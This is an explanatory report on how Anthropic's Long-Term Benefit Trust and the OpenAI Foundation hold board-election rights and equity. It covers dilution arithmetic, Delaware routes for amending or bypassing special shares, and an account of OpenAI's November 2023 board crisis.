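# Board-election rights and equity stakes as bases of mission control at Anthropic and OpenAI

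## How ownership, votes and board seats can be separated

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build the large AI models behind Claude and ChatGPT, respectively. Both have raised very large sums from investors who expect a return, but each also has a mission holder, an owner whose legal duty is to a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose most of its directors. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that chooses all of OpenAI's directors.

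Anthropic's mission holder relies on a legal control right alone, while OpenAI's, the Foundation, has both a control right and a large block of shares. The Foundation appoints directors through a separate, special share class, so it would keep that power even if its block were much smaller. The question is which arrangement lasts as a company raises new money, falls out with its backers or goes public.

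### What a share carries

In the simplest kind of company, every share carries the same rights: a claim on the company's value (dividends, and part of the price if somebody buys the whole company), a vote on general matters such as a merger, and a vote in the election of directors. The vote for directors matters most here because the board controls how the company is run. Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, where the state code's *§ 141. Board of directors* makes the board responsible for managing the company's business or directing those who do. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it explained that the board selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage the employees. Stockholders do not run the company, but they elect the directors and can remove or sue them.

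A company can separate ownership, votes and board seats through its certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document it files with the state. One vote per share is the default in the Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders* (2019), but the charter can change it. A company can also have more than one class of shares, each a set of shares with the same rights, if its charter lists the classes. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock*, a class may have full, limited or no voting rights. The charter may also give one class the right to elect one or more directors of its own, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. This is a special control right, meaning that it comes with the class of share, whatever fraction of the company the holder owns.

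Founders have used this freedom for years. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the examples of Google and Facebook, whose founders took shares with ten votes each while the public got one vote per share or none. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

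Anthropic separates ownership, votes and board seats more than most companies do. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, Class A stock has both value and votes, Class N stock has the same value but almost no votes, and the trust's Class T stock has no value but elects a majority of the board. Different groups can also elect different directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board's seven seats shortly before the listing. Common stockholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock (the investors' class) elected one, and the trust had the right to elect four.

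When votes are separated from economic ownership, "control" can be defined in more than one way. On the Nasdaq stock exchange, a controlled company is one where a single holder or group has more than half of the voting power. According to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, such a company is exempt from the exchange's requirement that a majority of directors be independent. Anthropic has this status. The Delaware Code defines a "controlling stockholder" more broadly, as one that has a majority of the votes for directors, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial authority over the business. An owner with one share and no claim on profits can therefore be a controlling stockholder if that share carries the right to choose a majority of the board, and its dealings with the company are then subject to special rules on approval and fairness.

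### Two companies with a public purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's operating company. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation may have to pursue only the highest value reasonably available for stockholders, whereas a PBC's directors must balance all three interests.

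The duty is loose, though. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A board could lean far towards profit or far towards the mission and stay within the law, so a great deal depends on who picks the directors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for wanting more than PBC status, saying that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but makes them accountable only to stockholders.

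Anthropic gave that choice to a purpose trust, which exists to carry out a declared aim rather than to hold property for particular people. The Delaware Code's *§ 3556 Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) recognizes such trusts and, because they have no beneficiaries to enforce them, provides for someone else to do so. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the LTBT as the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's own and that its five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Lichtenberg reported that four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, had joined in June. The trust's one Class T share gives it its majority of the board but has no economic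 value. That holding falls below both thresholds for suing over the balancing duty, so the trust could not sue by itself and would have to change the directors instead.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charitable nonprofit, an organization without owners whose assets serve a charitable purpose. Its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) made it a non-stock corporation, so investors cannot buy shares in it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The attorney general supervises the charitable assets. The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and in October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group PBC and took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's economic stake, its share of the company's value, at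 26% when the change took effect, then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. It appoints the company's whole board through its Class N shares, and most of the people it appoints are its own directors. For example, the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards at the same time.

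The Foundation's 26% stake would not have given it control of the company without its Class N shares. Microsoft received roughly 27% in the same transaction, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If votes had been proportional to shares, the Foundation would have had fewer votes than Microsoft, well short of the majority that wins elections and also below the one-third threshold in Delaware's test. The Foundation's control, like the LTBT's, rests on a special control right.

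It is hard to judge what equity adds to the right to elect directors. Equity brings money for the mission and gives the mission holder a reason to care about the share price, which may or may not help. Two older companies outside AI have tried variants of mission control with and without equity. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had a mission board with contractual rights and no equity. At the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, a foundation owns about a quarter of the capital and has most of the votes.

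### How dilution works

A growing company raises money by selling new shares, which dilutes the existing holders by reducing the fraction of the company they own. Cooley GO, a law firm's site for startups, gives a simple example in which a hundred people own one share each and the company sells a hundred new shares to a hundred more people. Each original holder's stake falls from 1% to 0.5%.

The general rule takes two lines to derive. Suppose a company has N shares and a holder owns a fraction s of them, which is s × N shares. The company issues M new shares to other people. The holder still has s × N shares, but the total is now N + M, so the new stake is s × N / (N + M). Let f be the fraction of the enlarged company that the new shares represent, so that f = M / (N + M). Then N / (N + M) is 1 − f, and

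new stake = s × (1 − f).

Here f is a fraction of the company after the sale. If a company with 100 shares issues 25 more, f is 25/125, or 20%, not 25%. Over several rounds the factors multiply, and their order doesn't matter.

A hypothetical shareholder starts with 26% of a company and a special share that elects four of its seven directors. The company then goes through three funding rounds, and the shareholder buys no shares in any of them.

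| Stage | New shares as a fraction of the enlarged company (f) | Economic stake | Directors the special share elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 26.0% | 4 of 7 |
| After round 1 | 10% | 23.4% | 4 of 7 |
| After round 2 | 15% | 19.9% | 4 of 7 |
| After round 3 | 20% | 15.9% | 4 of 7 |

The three factors, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, multiply to 0.612, so the holder has lost almost two fifths of its original percentage. The last column stays the same because the right to elect directors does not depend on the number of shares in the company. A holder that relies on ordinary votes has no such protection, and a narrow majority is especially easy to lose. A holder with 51% falls below half once the company sells others new shares amounting to 2% of the enlarged total.

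The holder's stake in the table can keep its dollar value even though its percentage falls. Suppose the company was worth $90 billion before the first round and sold $10 billion of new shares at a fair price. The cash raises the company's value to $100 billion, so the holder's stake goes from 26% of $90 billion to 23.4% of $100 billion, and both are worth $23.4 billion. *Equity dilution*, from Canada's development bank, BDC, includes a fall in the value of each share in its definition, but that happens only if the new shares are sold for less than they are worth, as is common when employees exercise old stock options. At a fair price, dilution reduces a holder's influence and its portion of future growth. If the holder's influence comes from a special share, dilution reduces only its portion of future growth.

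To keep a 26% stake, a mission holder would have to buy 26% of every new share issue. Anthropic closed a $65 billion round days before it first submitted listing papers, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. A 26% holder would have needed $16.9 billion in cash to maintain its percentage in a round of that size, and a charity whose wealth is mostly shares in the same company is unlikely to have that much.

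The right in the table's fixed column is also vulnerable, because it assumes a board of seven. If the company enlarges the board to nine and the special share still elects four directors, the holder loses its majority even if the company issues no new shares. Under the Delaware Code, the bylaws can set the size of the board unless the charter fixes it. A well-drafted right therefore lets the holder elect a majority of the board, whatever its size, and Anthropic's S-1 describes the trust's directors in that way.

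### Three pressures on a mission holder

New funding is the most regular of the pressures, and its effects go beyond the arithmetic above. Under the Delaware Code the board authorizes new stock, so the directors a mission holder has chosen may be the ones who dilute that holder. They may well be right to do so if the company cannot pursue its mission without the money. Investors also bargain over terms. Anthropic disclosed that when it created Class T at the close of an investment round, it also added a board seat for investors in that round and later ones to fill. A funding round can leave the wording of a special control right unchanged while adding new rights alongside it.

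Another pressure comes from investors or staff who want the company to change course. They may try to change the charter or go to court, but even without doing so, investors can decline to put in more money and employees can leave. A right to elect directors does not protect against either. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control in November 2023 and still reversed its dismissal of the chief executive within five days.

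Public listing is the third. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and OpenAI plans to list too. Before Anthropic listed, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance. A listing brings in owners who never negotiated with the company and can sell at any moment, and the share price shows publicly how investors react to the board's decisions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because Anthropic is a PBC. A discount would increase dilution when the company sold new shares. If buyers valued the invented $90 billion company at only $72 billion, raising the same $10 billion would mean selling 12.2% of the enlarged company instead of 10%,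 and the 26% holder would end up with 22.8% instead of 23.4%. A mission holder with only a right to elect directors would lose nothing directly, although its directors would have to explain the share price to everyone else.

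## How a special share can be changed, bypassed or ended under Delaware law

Dilution leaves a special share's right to elect directors intact, but a company's board and its other stockholders can still take that right away. They can change the share's terms or move the business into a company where the share does not exist.

Delaware treats each of these acts as a separate procedure with its own vote. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, an act that follows the rules for one procedure is generally valid, even if another procedure would have reached the same result and required more people to agree. Whoever drafts the charter therefore has to address each procedure by name, usually through a protective provision, which requires the consent of a particular class for a given corporate act. The OpenAI Foundation obtained some such consent rights in 2025.

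| Route | Who must agree if the charter is silent | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | The board, a majority of the voting stock, and the affected class if the change is adverse to it | Class consent to any change that touches the share |
| Merger | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Class consent to every merger |
| Conversion into another kind of entity, or a move to another state | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Class consent to every conversion |
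| Sale of the main assets | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Class consent to sales above a set size |
| New voting stock | The board alone if the charter already authorizes the stock, otherwise as for an amendment | Class consent to any new stock that votes for directors |
| Larger board | Whoever can change the bylaws | A right to elect a majority of the board, whatever its size |
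| Side contract | The board and the stockholder who signs | A specific ban in the charter, and limits on what the holder may sign |
| Change to the holder itself | Whoever the trust agreement names or, for a nonprofit, a majority of its directors | A high threshold in the holder's own documents |

Most of these routes begin with the board, so a mission holder that elects a majority of directors has some protection whatever the charter contains. But those directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders rather than to the holder alone, and a director who believes the company needs an investor's money may vote against the holder's wishes. The holder can usually remove that director, but perhaps not before the board has signed a deal.

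### Charter amendments and the class vote

Section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* governs charter amendments. The board first passes a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. Stockholders holding a majority of all the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, so a share that isn't voted counts against the amendment. If a class has the right to vote separately, a majority of that class must also approve.

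Section 242(b)(2) gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would change the number of authorized shares in the class, change their par value (a nominal amount per share), or alter the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. The class has this vote even if the charter gives it none. If the class consists of one share, its holder can veto such an amendment.

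The rule on the number of authorized shares is vital for a one-share class. If a company could raise that number from one to three and issue the two new shares to friendly investors, they would outvote the original holder two to one within its own class. By default, the holder can block the increase, but a charter may waive this part of the class vote and let a majority of the company's voting stock decide. A mission holder should check that its charter contains no such waiver.

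Delaware judges have read "powers, preferences, or special rights" narrowly. In 2022 Fox Corporation proposed an amendment to shield its officers from damages for carelessness. Its Class A stockholders, who had almost no votes, argued that the amendment took away their power to sue and so needed their consent. The Delaware courts rejected the argument because, as the law firm Morris James summarizes the result, the right to sue is not a "power" of the class. An amendment could therefore weaken a special share in practice without triggering the class vote. If a new clause gave investors a veto over the choice of chief executive, the mission holder would still elect its directors but might not have a statutory right to vote on the change. A term requiring the holder's consent to any amendment that directly or indirectly affects the share would be safer.

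A charter can also require more than a majority vote for an action. Under § 242(b)(4), only the same larger vote can remove that requirement, so stockholders with 51% of the votes cannot repeal an 80% requirement and then take the action it blocked.

### Mergers and the *Avatex* case

In a merger, two companies combine and one survives. Under Section 251 of the Delaware Code, the board must approve a merger agreement, and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then adopt it. Section 251 does not require a class vote. Yet a merger can do everything a charter amendment can, because the agreement may rewrite the surviving company's charter or end the other company's charter. The agreement also sets what each share becomes, which may be new stock, cash or something else.

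The leading case on this gap is *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion. Avatex had common stock and preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for payment. On April 13, 1998, it created a subsidiary called Xetava, and the next day it announced that Avatex would merge into Xetava. Xetava would survive and take the name Avatex. The preferred holders would receive about 73% of its common stock, but they would lose their special protections along with the old charter. Avatex did not plan to ask for the preferred holders' consent, although that charter required two thirds of one series of them to consent to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of its terms, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

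The lower court sided with Avatex. It relied on a 1989 ruling, in a case about the merger of Warner Communications with Time, that similar preferred holders had no class vote. The judge in that case reasoned that the harm to the holders came from converting their shares into a different security, which § 251 allows, and not from the changes to Warner's charter.

Veasey reversed the decision because Warner's charter had lacked the words about mergers. He relied on the word "consolidation", which means a transaction in which both companies disappear into a new one, leaving no surviving charter to amend. If the vote covered only amendments to a surviving charter, as Avatex claimed, the word would have had no function, so he reasoned that the drafters must have meant to cover charters that disappear. The merger would make Avatex's charter a legal nullity, which Veasey held was a repeal.

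He then explained the effect of different wordings. A right to vote on an "amendment, alteration or repeal" does not give the class a vote on a merger. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives it a vote if the merger harms the class by removing charter terms. A right to vote on any merger is broader still. Special rights must be express, so courts will not supply wording that a drafter left out.

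The middle wording has a weakness in cash mergers that matters more to a mission holder than to an investor. The Avatex plaintiffs accepted that they would have had no class vote if the merger had paid them in cash, and Veasey repeated the point without disagreeing. An investor would at least receive something of value, but the holder of a share with no economic value might receive almost nothing and would lose all its power over the company. A court might well refuse to extend the plaintiffs' concession that far, but a mission holder with a veto over every merger would not depend on that ruling.

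### A worked example

In a hypothetical company, a trust holds the only special share, which elects four of the seven directors and has no other vote. The charter forbids any amendment, alteration or repeal of the share's rights without the trust's consent, but it does not mention mergers. Investors and employees hold 100 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The company is running out of money, and a new investor will fund it only if the trust's power ends.

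The board first tries an amendment. One of the trust's four directors sides with the board's other three, and the board approves it 4–3. The holders of 60 million ordinary shares vote for it, but the amendment fails because the trust, the only holder in its class, votes no.

The company then forms a subsidiary whose charter has only ordinary shares, which elect the whole board. The same four directors approve a merger of the company into the subsidiary, as does the subsidiary's board, which they appointed. The same 60 million shares vote in favor, and the merger needs only more than 50 million. When the merger takes effect, the old company and its charter cease to exist. Each ordinary share becomes one share of the new company, and the trust receives $100 for its special share. The business keeps the same staff, customers and owners, but the trust can no longer elect directors.

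A block of ordinary shares would also have helped the trust here. With 26 million of the 100 million shares, it could have forced the merger's supporters to win more than 50 million of the remaining 74 million, or about 68% of them. After the three funding rounds described earlier, which cut a 26% stake to 15.9%, they would have needed only about 59%. The protection from equity shrinks with each round, whereas a charter veto over mergers would have let the trust stop the deal whatever the size of its stake.

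The trust could still go to court. Delaware judges review directors' actions first for legal authority and then for fairness, and Veasey ruled only on legal authority. The trust might persuade a judge that the four directors had breached their duties, but it would have to argue about their motives and the company's need for money. A merger veto would have let it simply refuse.

### Conversions

A company can also convert into another kind of entity, or into a corporation of another state, under § 266. The advertising technology company Trade Desk used this section in 2024 to move from Delaware to Nevada. Its charter required two thirds of the voting power to "amend or repeal" certain articles. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, held about 49% of the voting power, nearly an ordinary majority but well short of two thirds. A stockholder argued that the move needed a two-thirds vote because it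 would leave the company with a different charter.

In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, Fioravanti (2024) rejected a stockholder's argument that the company's conversion needed a two-thirds vote. The judge held that the two-thirds requirement covered amendments under § 242, and that a conversion under § 266 was a different act. The stockholder had considerably weakened the argument by conceding that a merger to the same end would not have needed two thirds either. McCarter & English's *Chancery Holds Proposed Conversion From Delaware Corporation to Nevada Corporation* quotes the court's advice that drafters who want wider coverage must use "clear, express language".

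Until 2022, a conversion needed the consent of every outstanding share, voting or not, so any shareholder, including the holder of a special share, could block it. Delaware then lowered the default requirement to a majority of the voting stock. For companies incorporated before August 1, 2022, a charter restriction on mergers also applies to conversions unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. The charter of a company incorporated later needs to name conversions to be sure of restricting them. The words "or otherwise" in the *Avatex* formula may cover conversions, but it would be unwise for a mission holder to rely on that.

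### Moving the assets, adding votes and adding seats

If a company sells substantially all of its assets, the holder of the special share still elects its board, but the company now holds cash and the buyer runs the business under its own charter. Section 271 requires the board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve such a sale. A charter can also require a class vote, and the Delaware Supreme Court enforced one in *Stream TV Networks v. SeeCubic* in 2022. Morris James notes that the court found no exception for insolvent companies. That helps a mission holder because creditors and rescuers have the most leverage when the company cannot pay its debts.

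A sale in pieces, none large enough to count as substantially all of the company's assets, is harder to guard against. The founders of Goosehead Insurance addressed this in a 2018 agreement, quoted in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026). The company needed their approval to buy or sell any asset for more than 15% of its total assets, to merge, to make most issues of new equity above $50 million, or to change its charter, its bylaws or the size of its board. Few mission holders could expect to get rights this broad, but the list shows how many separate acts the founders' lawyers thought they had to cover.

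Issuing new stock can also threaten a special share. A board cannot create a class of shares on its own, and the Delaware Code requires the charter to limit the number of shares in each class. However, many charters authorize some "blank check" preferred stock, whose voting rights the board sets later by resolution, as § 151 of the Code permits. *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports a Delaware judge's remark that a board could use this authority to issue a "golden share" with a right to appoint directors. This would be a convenient way to create a mission holder's share, but a hostile board could use it to create a rival share.

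The holder of the special share cannot be outvoted on its own directors, however much ordinary stock the company issues. But new stock can change who holds the majority needed to approve a merger or asset sale, so the holder also needs a veto over those acts. Adding ordinary stock is easier once it is listed on a stock exchange. Under § 242(d), a company can usually increase the authorized number of shares in a listed class if more votes are cast for the increase than against it, rather than needing a majority of all outstanding shares.

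The holder can guard against the addition of board seats by asking for both a veto over changes in the board's size and a right to elect a majority at any size. The holder also needs to consider committees, because a board can delegate decisions to a few of its members, and a holder who elects most of the directors may have none of them on the committee making an important decision.

A special right can also end on its own terms. The Goosehead founders' rights last only while they own at least 10% of the common stock. They have sold enough to lose their majority of the votes but have kept the rights. A clause like this in a mission holder's charter would tie control to the economic stake. If a holder started at 26% and bought nothing in six funding rounds that each sold 15% of the enlarged company, its stake would fall to 9.8% and it would lose its control right.

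### Side contracts and the *Moelis* litigation

Goosehead's founders got their powers by contract rather than through the charter, and for two years it was unclear whether Delaware law allowed that. A case about Moelis & Company, an investment bank, had raised the doubt. When Ken Moelis took the bank public, he signed an agreement with it. Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* recounts that the agreement required his approval for almost anything the board did. It also let him control the board's committees and, in effect, choose most of its members. A pension fund that owned shares sued nine years later.

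In February 2024 Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, held that many of the terms took away authority that § 141(a) gives to the board. These included eighteen requirements for Moelis's prior approval. Such limits could go in a charter but not in an ordinary contract. He also held that the terms were void, meaning that they never had any effect and could not be repaired, so the company could not use the nine-year delay as a defense.

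Many listed companies had similar agreements, and the legislature acted within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since August 1, 2024, lets a company make contracts with current or future stockholders that bar it from certain actions or require someone's consent first. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in exchange. The section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the *Moelis* appeal continued under the old law.

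The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on January 20, 2026. As Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the terms were at most voidable, meaning that they stood unless somebody challenged them in time. The pension fund had waited too long. The court did not decide whether the terms had violated § 141(a). It applied the same reasoning on May 7 in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026), where the stockholder conceded that delay now barred her claim that the terms were invalid on their face. In June, Laster approved the Goosehead settlement, which left the founders with most of their veto but allowed the board to act without them where its legal duties required it.

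For new agreements, § 122(18) matters more than the appeal. Under it, a contract term that is contrary to the charter cannot be enforced against the company, so an investor's contract cannot cancel a director-election right that the charter gives to a special share. But a contract can still give others vetoes over the board's decisions. A mission holder might elect the whole board, for example, and the directors might still need an investor's permission to replace the chief executive or delay a product. A general charter clause giving the board power over these matters would not help, because under the statute a contractual restriction does not conflict with the charter merely because the charter empowers the board to act. The charter would have to ban such contracts specifically or require the mission holder's consent to them.

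The holder can also agree to limit how it uses its votes. Section 122(18) covers contracts that induce a stockholder to act or refrain from acting, so a mission holder could promise an investor not to use its votes. Company law leaves that choice largely to the holder, but the law that governs the holder itself restrains it.

### Changing the holder

Even if a charter fully protects a special share, the trust that owns the share can be changed. A new trust agreement could alter who picks the trustees or what goals they must pursue without requiring a class vote under § 242, because the company's charter would stay the same. The trust agreement determines who can make such changes. When Anthropic announced the LTBT in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Such a power lets stockholders avoid the class vote,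 so the protection depends as much on the size of the required supermajority as on the terms of the share.

A nonprofit that holds a special share has a similar weakness. Under § 242(b)(3), a majority of the directors of a nonstock corporation can amend its charter, including its purposes, unless the charter also requires a vote of its members. Without that requirement, the company's investors and others inside the nonprofit have no formal role, so a board that picks its own successors could narrow the nonprofit's mission by itself.

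An attorney general is the main outside check. Under § 124 of the Delaware Code, Delaware's attorney general can sue to dissolve a corporation or to stop it from doing unauthorized business. Supervision of a charity, such as California's over OpenAI's nonprofit, goes further. A charity that gave up a controlling share for less than it was worth, or abandoned the purpose for which it held the share, could expect an inquiry even if its board had approved the decision. This protection depends on the attorney general's priorities and budget, and an attorney general who can block a change can also negotiate over it and approve it. A noncharitable purpose trust like the LTBT has no such supervisor and depends on whoever has the power to enforce it.

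## OpenAI in November 2023: a board with full legal control reverses itself in five days

Most of the routes around a special share described so far require a vote, a filing or a signed contract. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board lost a fight over who would run the company, and its opponents used none of these. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

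### The capped-profit structure

By 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it moved most of its employees into a new partnership, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. According to OpenAI (2019), returns to investors and employees were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times the money they put in, and OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. Any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

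These economic rights gave their holders no control. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring plans, described the nonprofit's power over the business as "full management control". Even Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, although *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) reports that it held a 49% stake in the for-profit branch. The Fletcher School puts Microsoft's total investment by 2024 at more than $13 billion.

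Every OpenAI investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter (here a statement of principles, separate from the certificate of incorporation) came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. TechRepublic quotes the operating agreement as advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". To keep directors' finances from influencing their decisions, OpenAI let only a minority of them hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

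The nonprofit had no shareholders who could replace the board. Its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without notice or a meeting. In November 2023 the board had six directors. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a research center on technology and security. Three more directors had left not long before. Sutskever later testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but that it was not feasible until those three left.

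### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

Much of the detail about the next few days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The case went to trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether the directors were right about Altman.

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document and many of the messages that followed it. The four directors told Altman of their decision on a video call around noon on Friday. In a public statement, reprinted by Fortune (2023), they said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They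 also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed. Microsoft had received almost no warning.

Investors began pressing for Altman's return over the weekend. One of them, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, making a 0.001% stake worth $860,000. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. By Saturday the directors were discussing terms for Altman's return and their own resignations, but they let a deadline pass without an agreement.

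The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. OpenAI had already announced in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati was by then trying to rehire Altman, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly turned the job down. The board defended Altman's dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

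Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, and Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee. On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the directors a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned. The usual count is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97%, though Field reports more than 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal. Early that morning, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning, citing Sutskever's signature as evidence.

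The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday, November 22. A week later OpenAI confirmed the new board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, was chair, and the other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board. Thrive's share purchase went ahead.

### Why the directors yielded

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. No investor outvoted the directors, and no court ordered them to step down. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the four remaining board seats and could have kept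 both Shear and their own positions. But if everyone who signed the letter had then left, they would have controlled a company with about 25 employees.

Microsoft made that threat believable. Employees who quit a company usually lose access to its technology and equipment. But Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied much of its computing power, so the staff could have moved there together and continued similar work. The board's right to hire and fire executives didn't let it prevent this. The warnings in the investment papers didn't help either, because investors and employees had accepted that they might lose returns for the sake of the mission, but had not promised to keep funding OpenAI or working there.

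The directors also disagreed about what the mission required. According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he testified he signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

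If a mission holder's directors believe that the mission needs a working company at the front of the field, they will probably give in to a credible threat of mass resignation, and the people making the threat may know that. Directors who would accept the company's collapse can hold out longer, and they might be right to if the company had become dangerous. In OpenAI's case, though, the staff and technology would have gone to Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any control.

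Legal control still gave the directors something to bargain with, because only they could appoint their successors. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation of his conduct. Altman's exclusion from the board lasted only until March 2024, when the investigating law firm, WilmerHale, concluded that his behavior "did not mandate removal" and he rejoined along with three new directors.

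### Poor preparation as a rival explanation

Perhaps the board lost because it handled the dismissal badly, and a better-prepared board with the same powers would have won. A good deal of evidence supports this. Nadella testified that the dismissal was "amateur city" and that he "never got clarity" about the reasons for it, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had accused Altman of a pattern of lying in a 52-page memo to them, but much of the material came from Murati, and he had not checked several of the stories with the people involved. He also had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

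Choosing Murati as interim chief executive was probably the board's most damaging mistake. She had criticized Altman's management for more than a year, and she testified that he had been "creating chaos". Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her own conversations with the directors had influenced their decision. In Toner's account, Murati waited to see which way the wind was blowing, not realizing that "she was the wind". The directors could have found out before Friday whether she would defend them.

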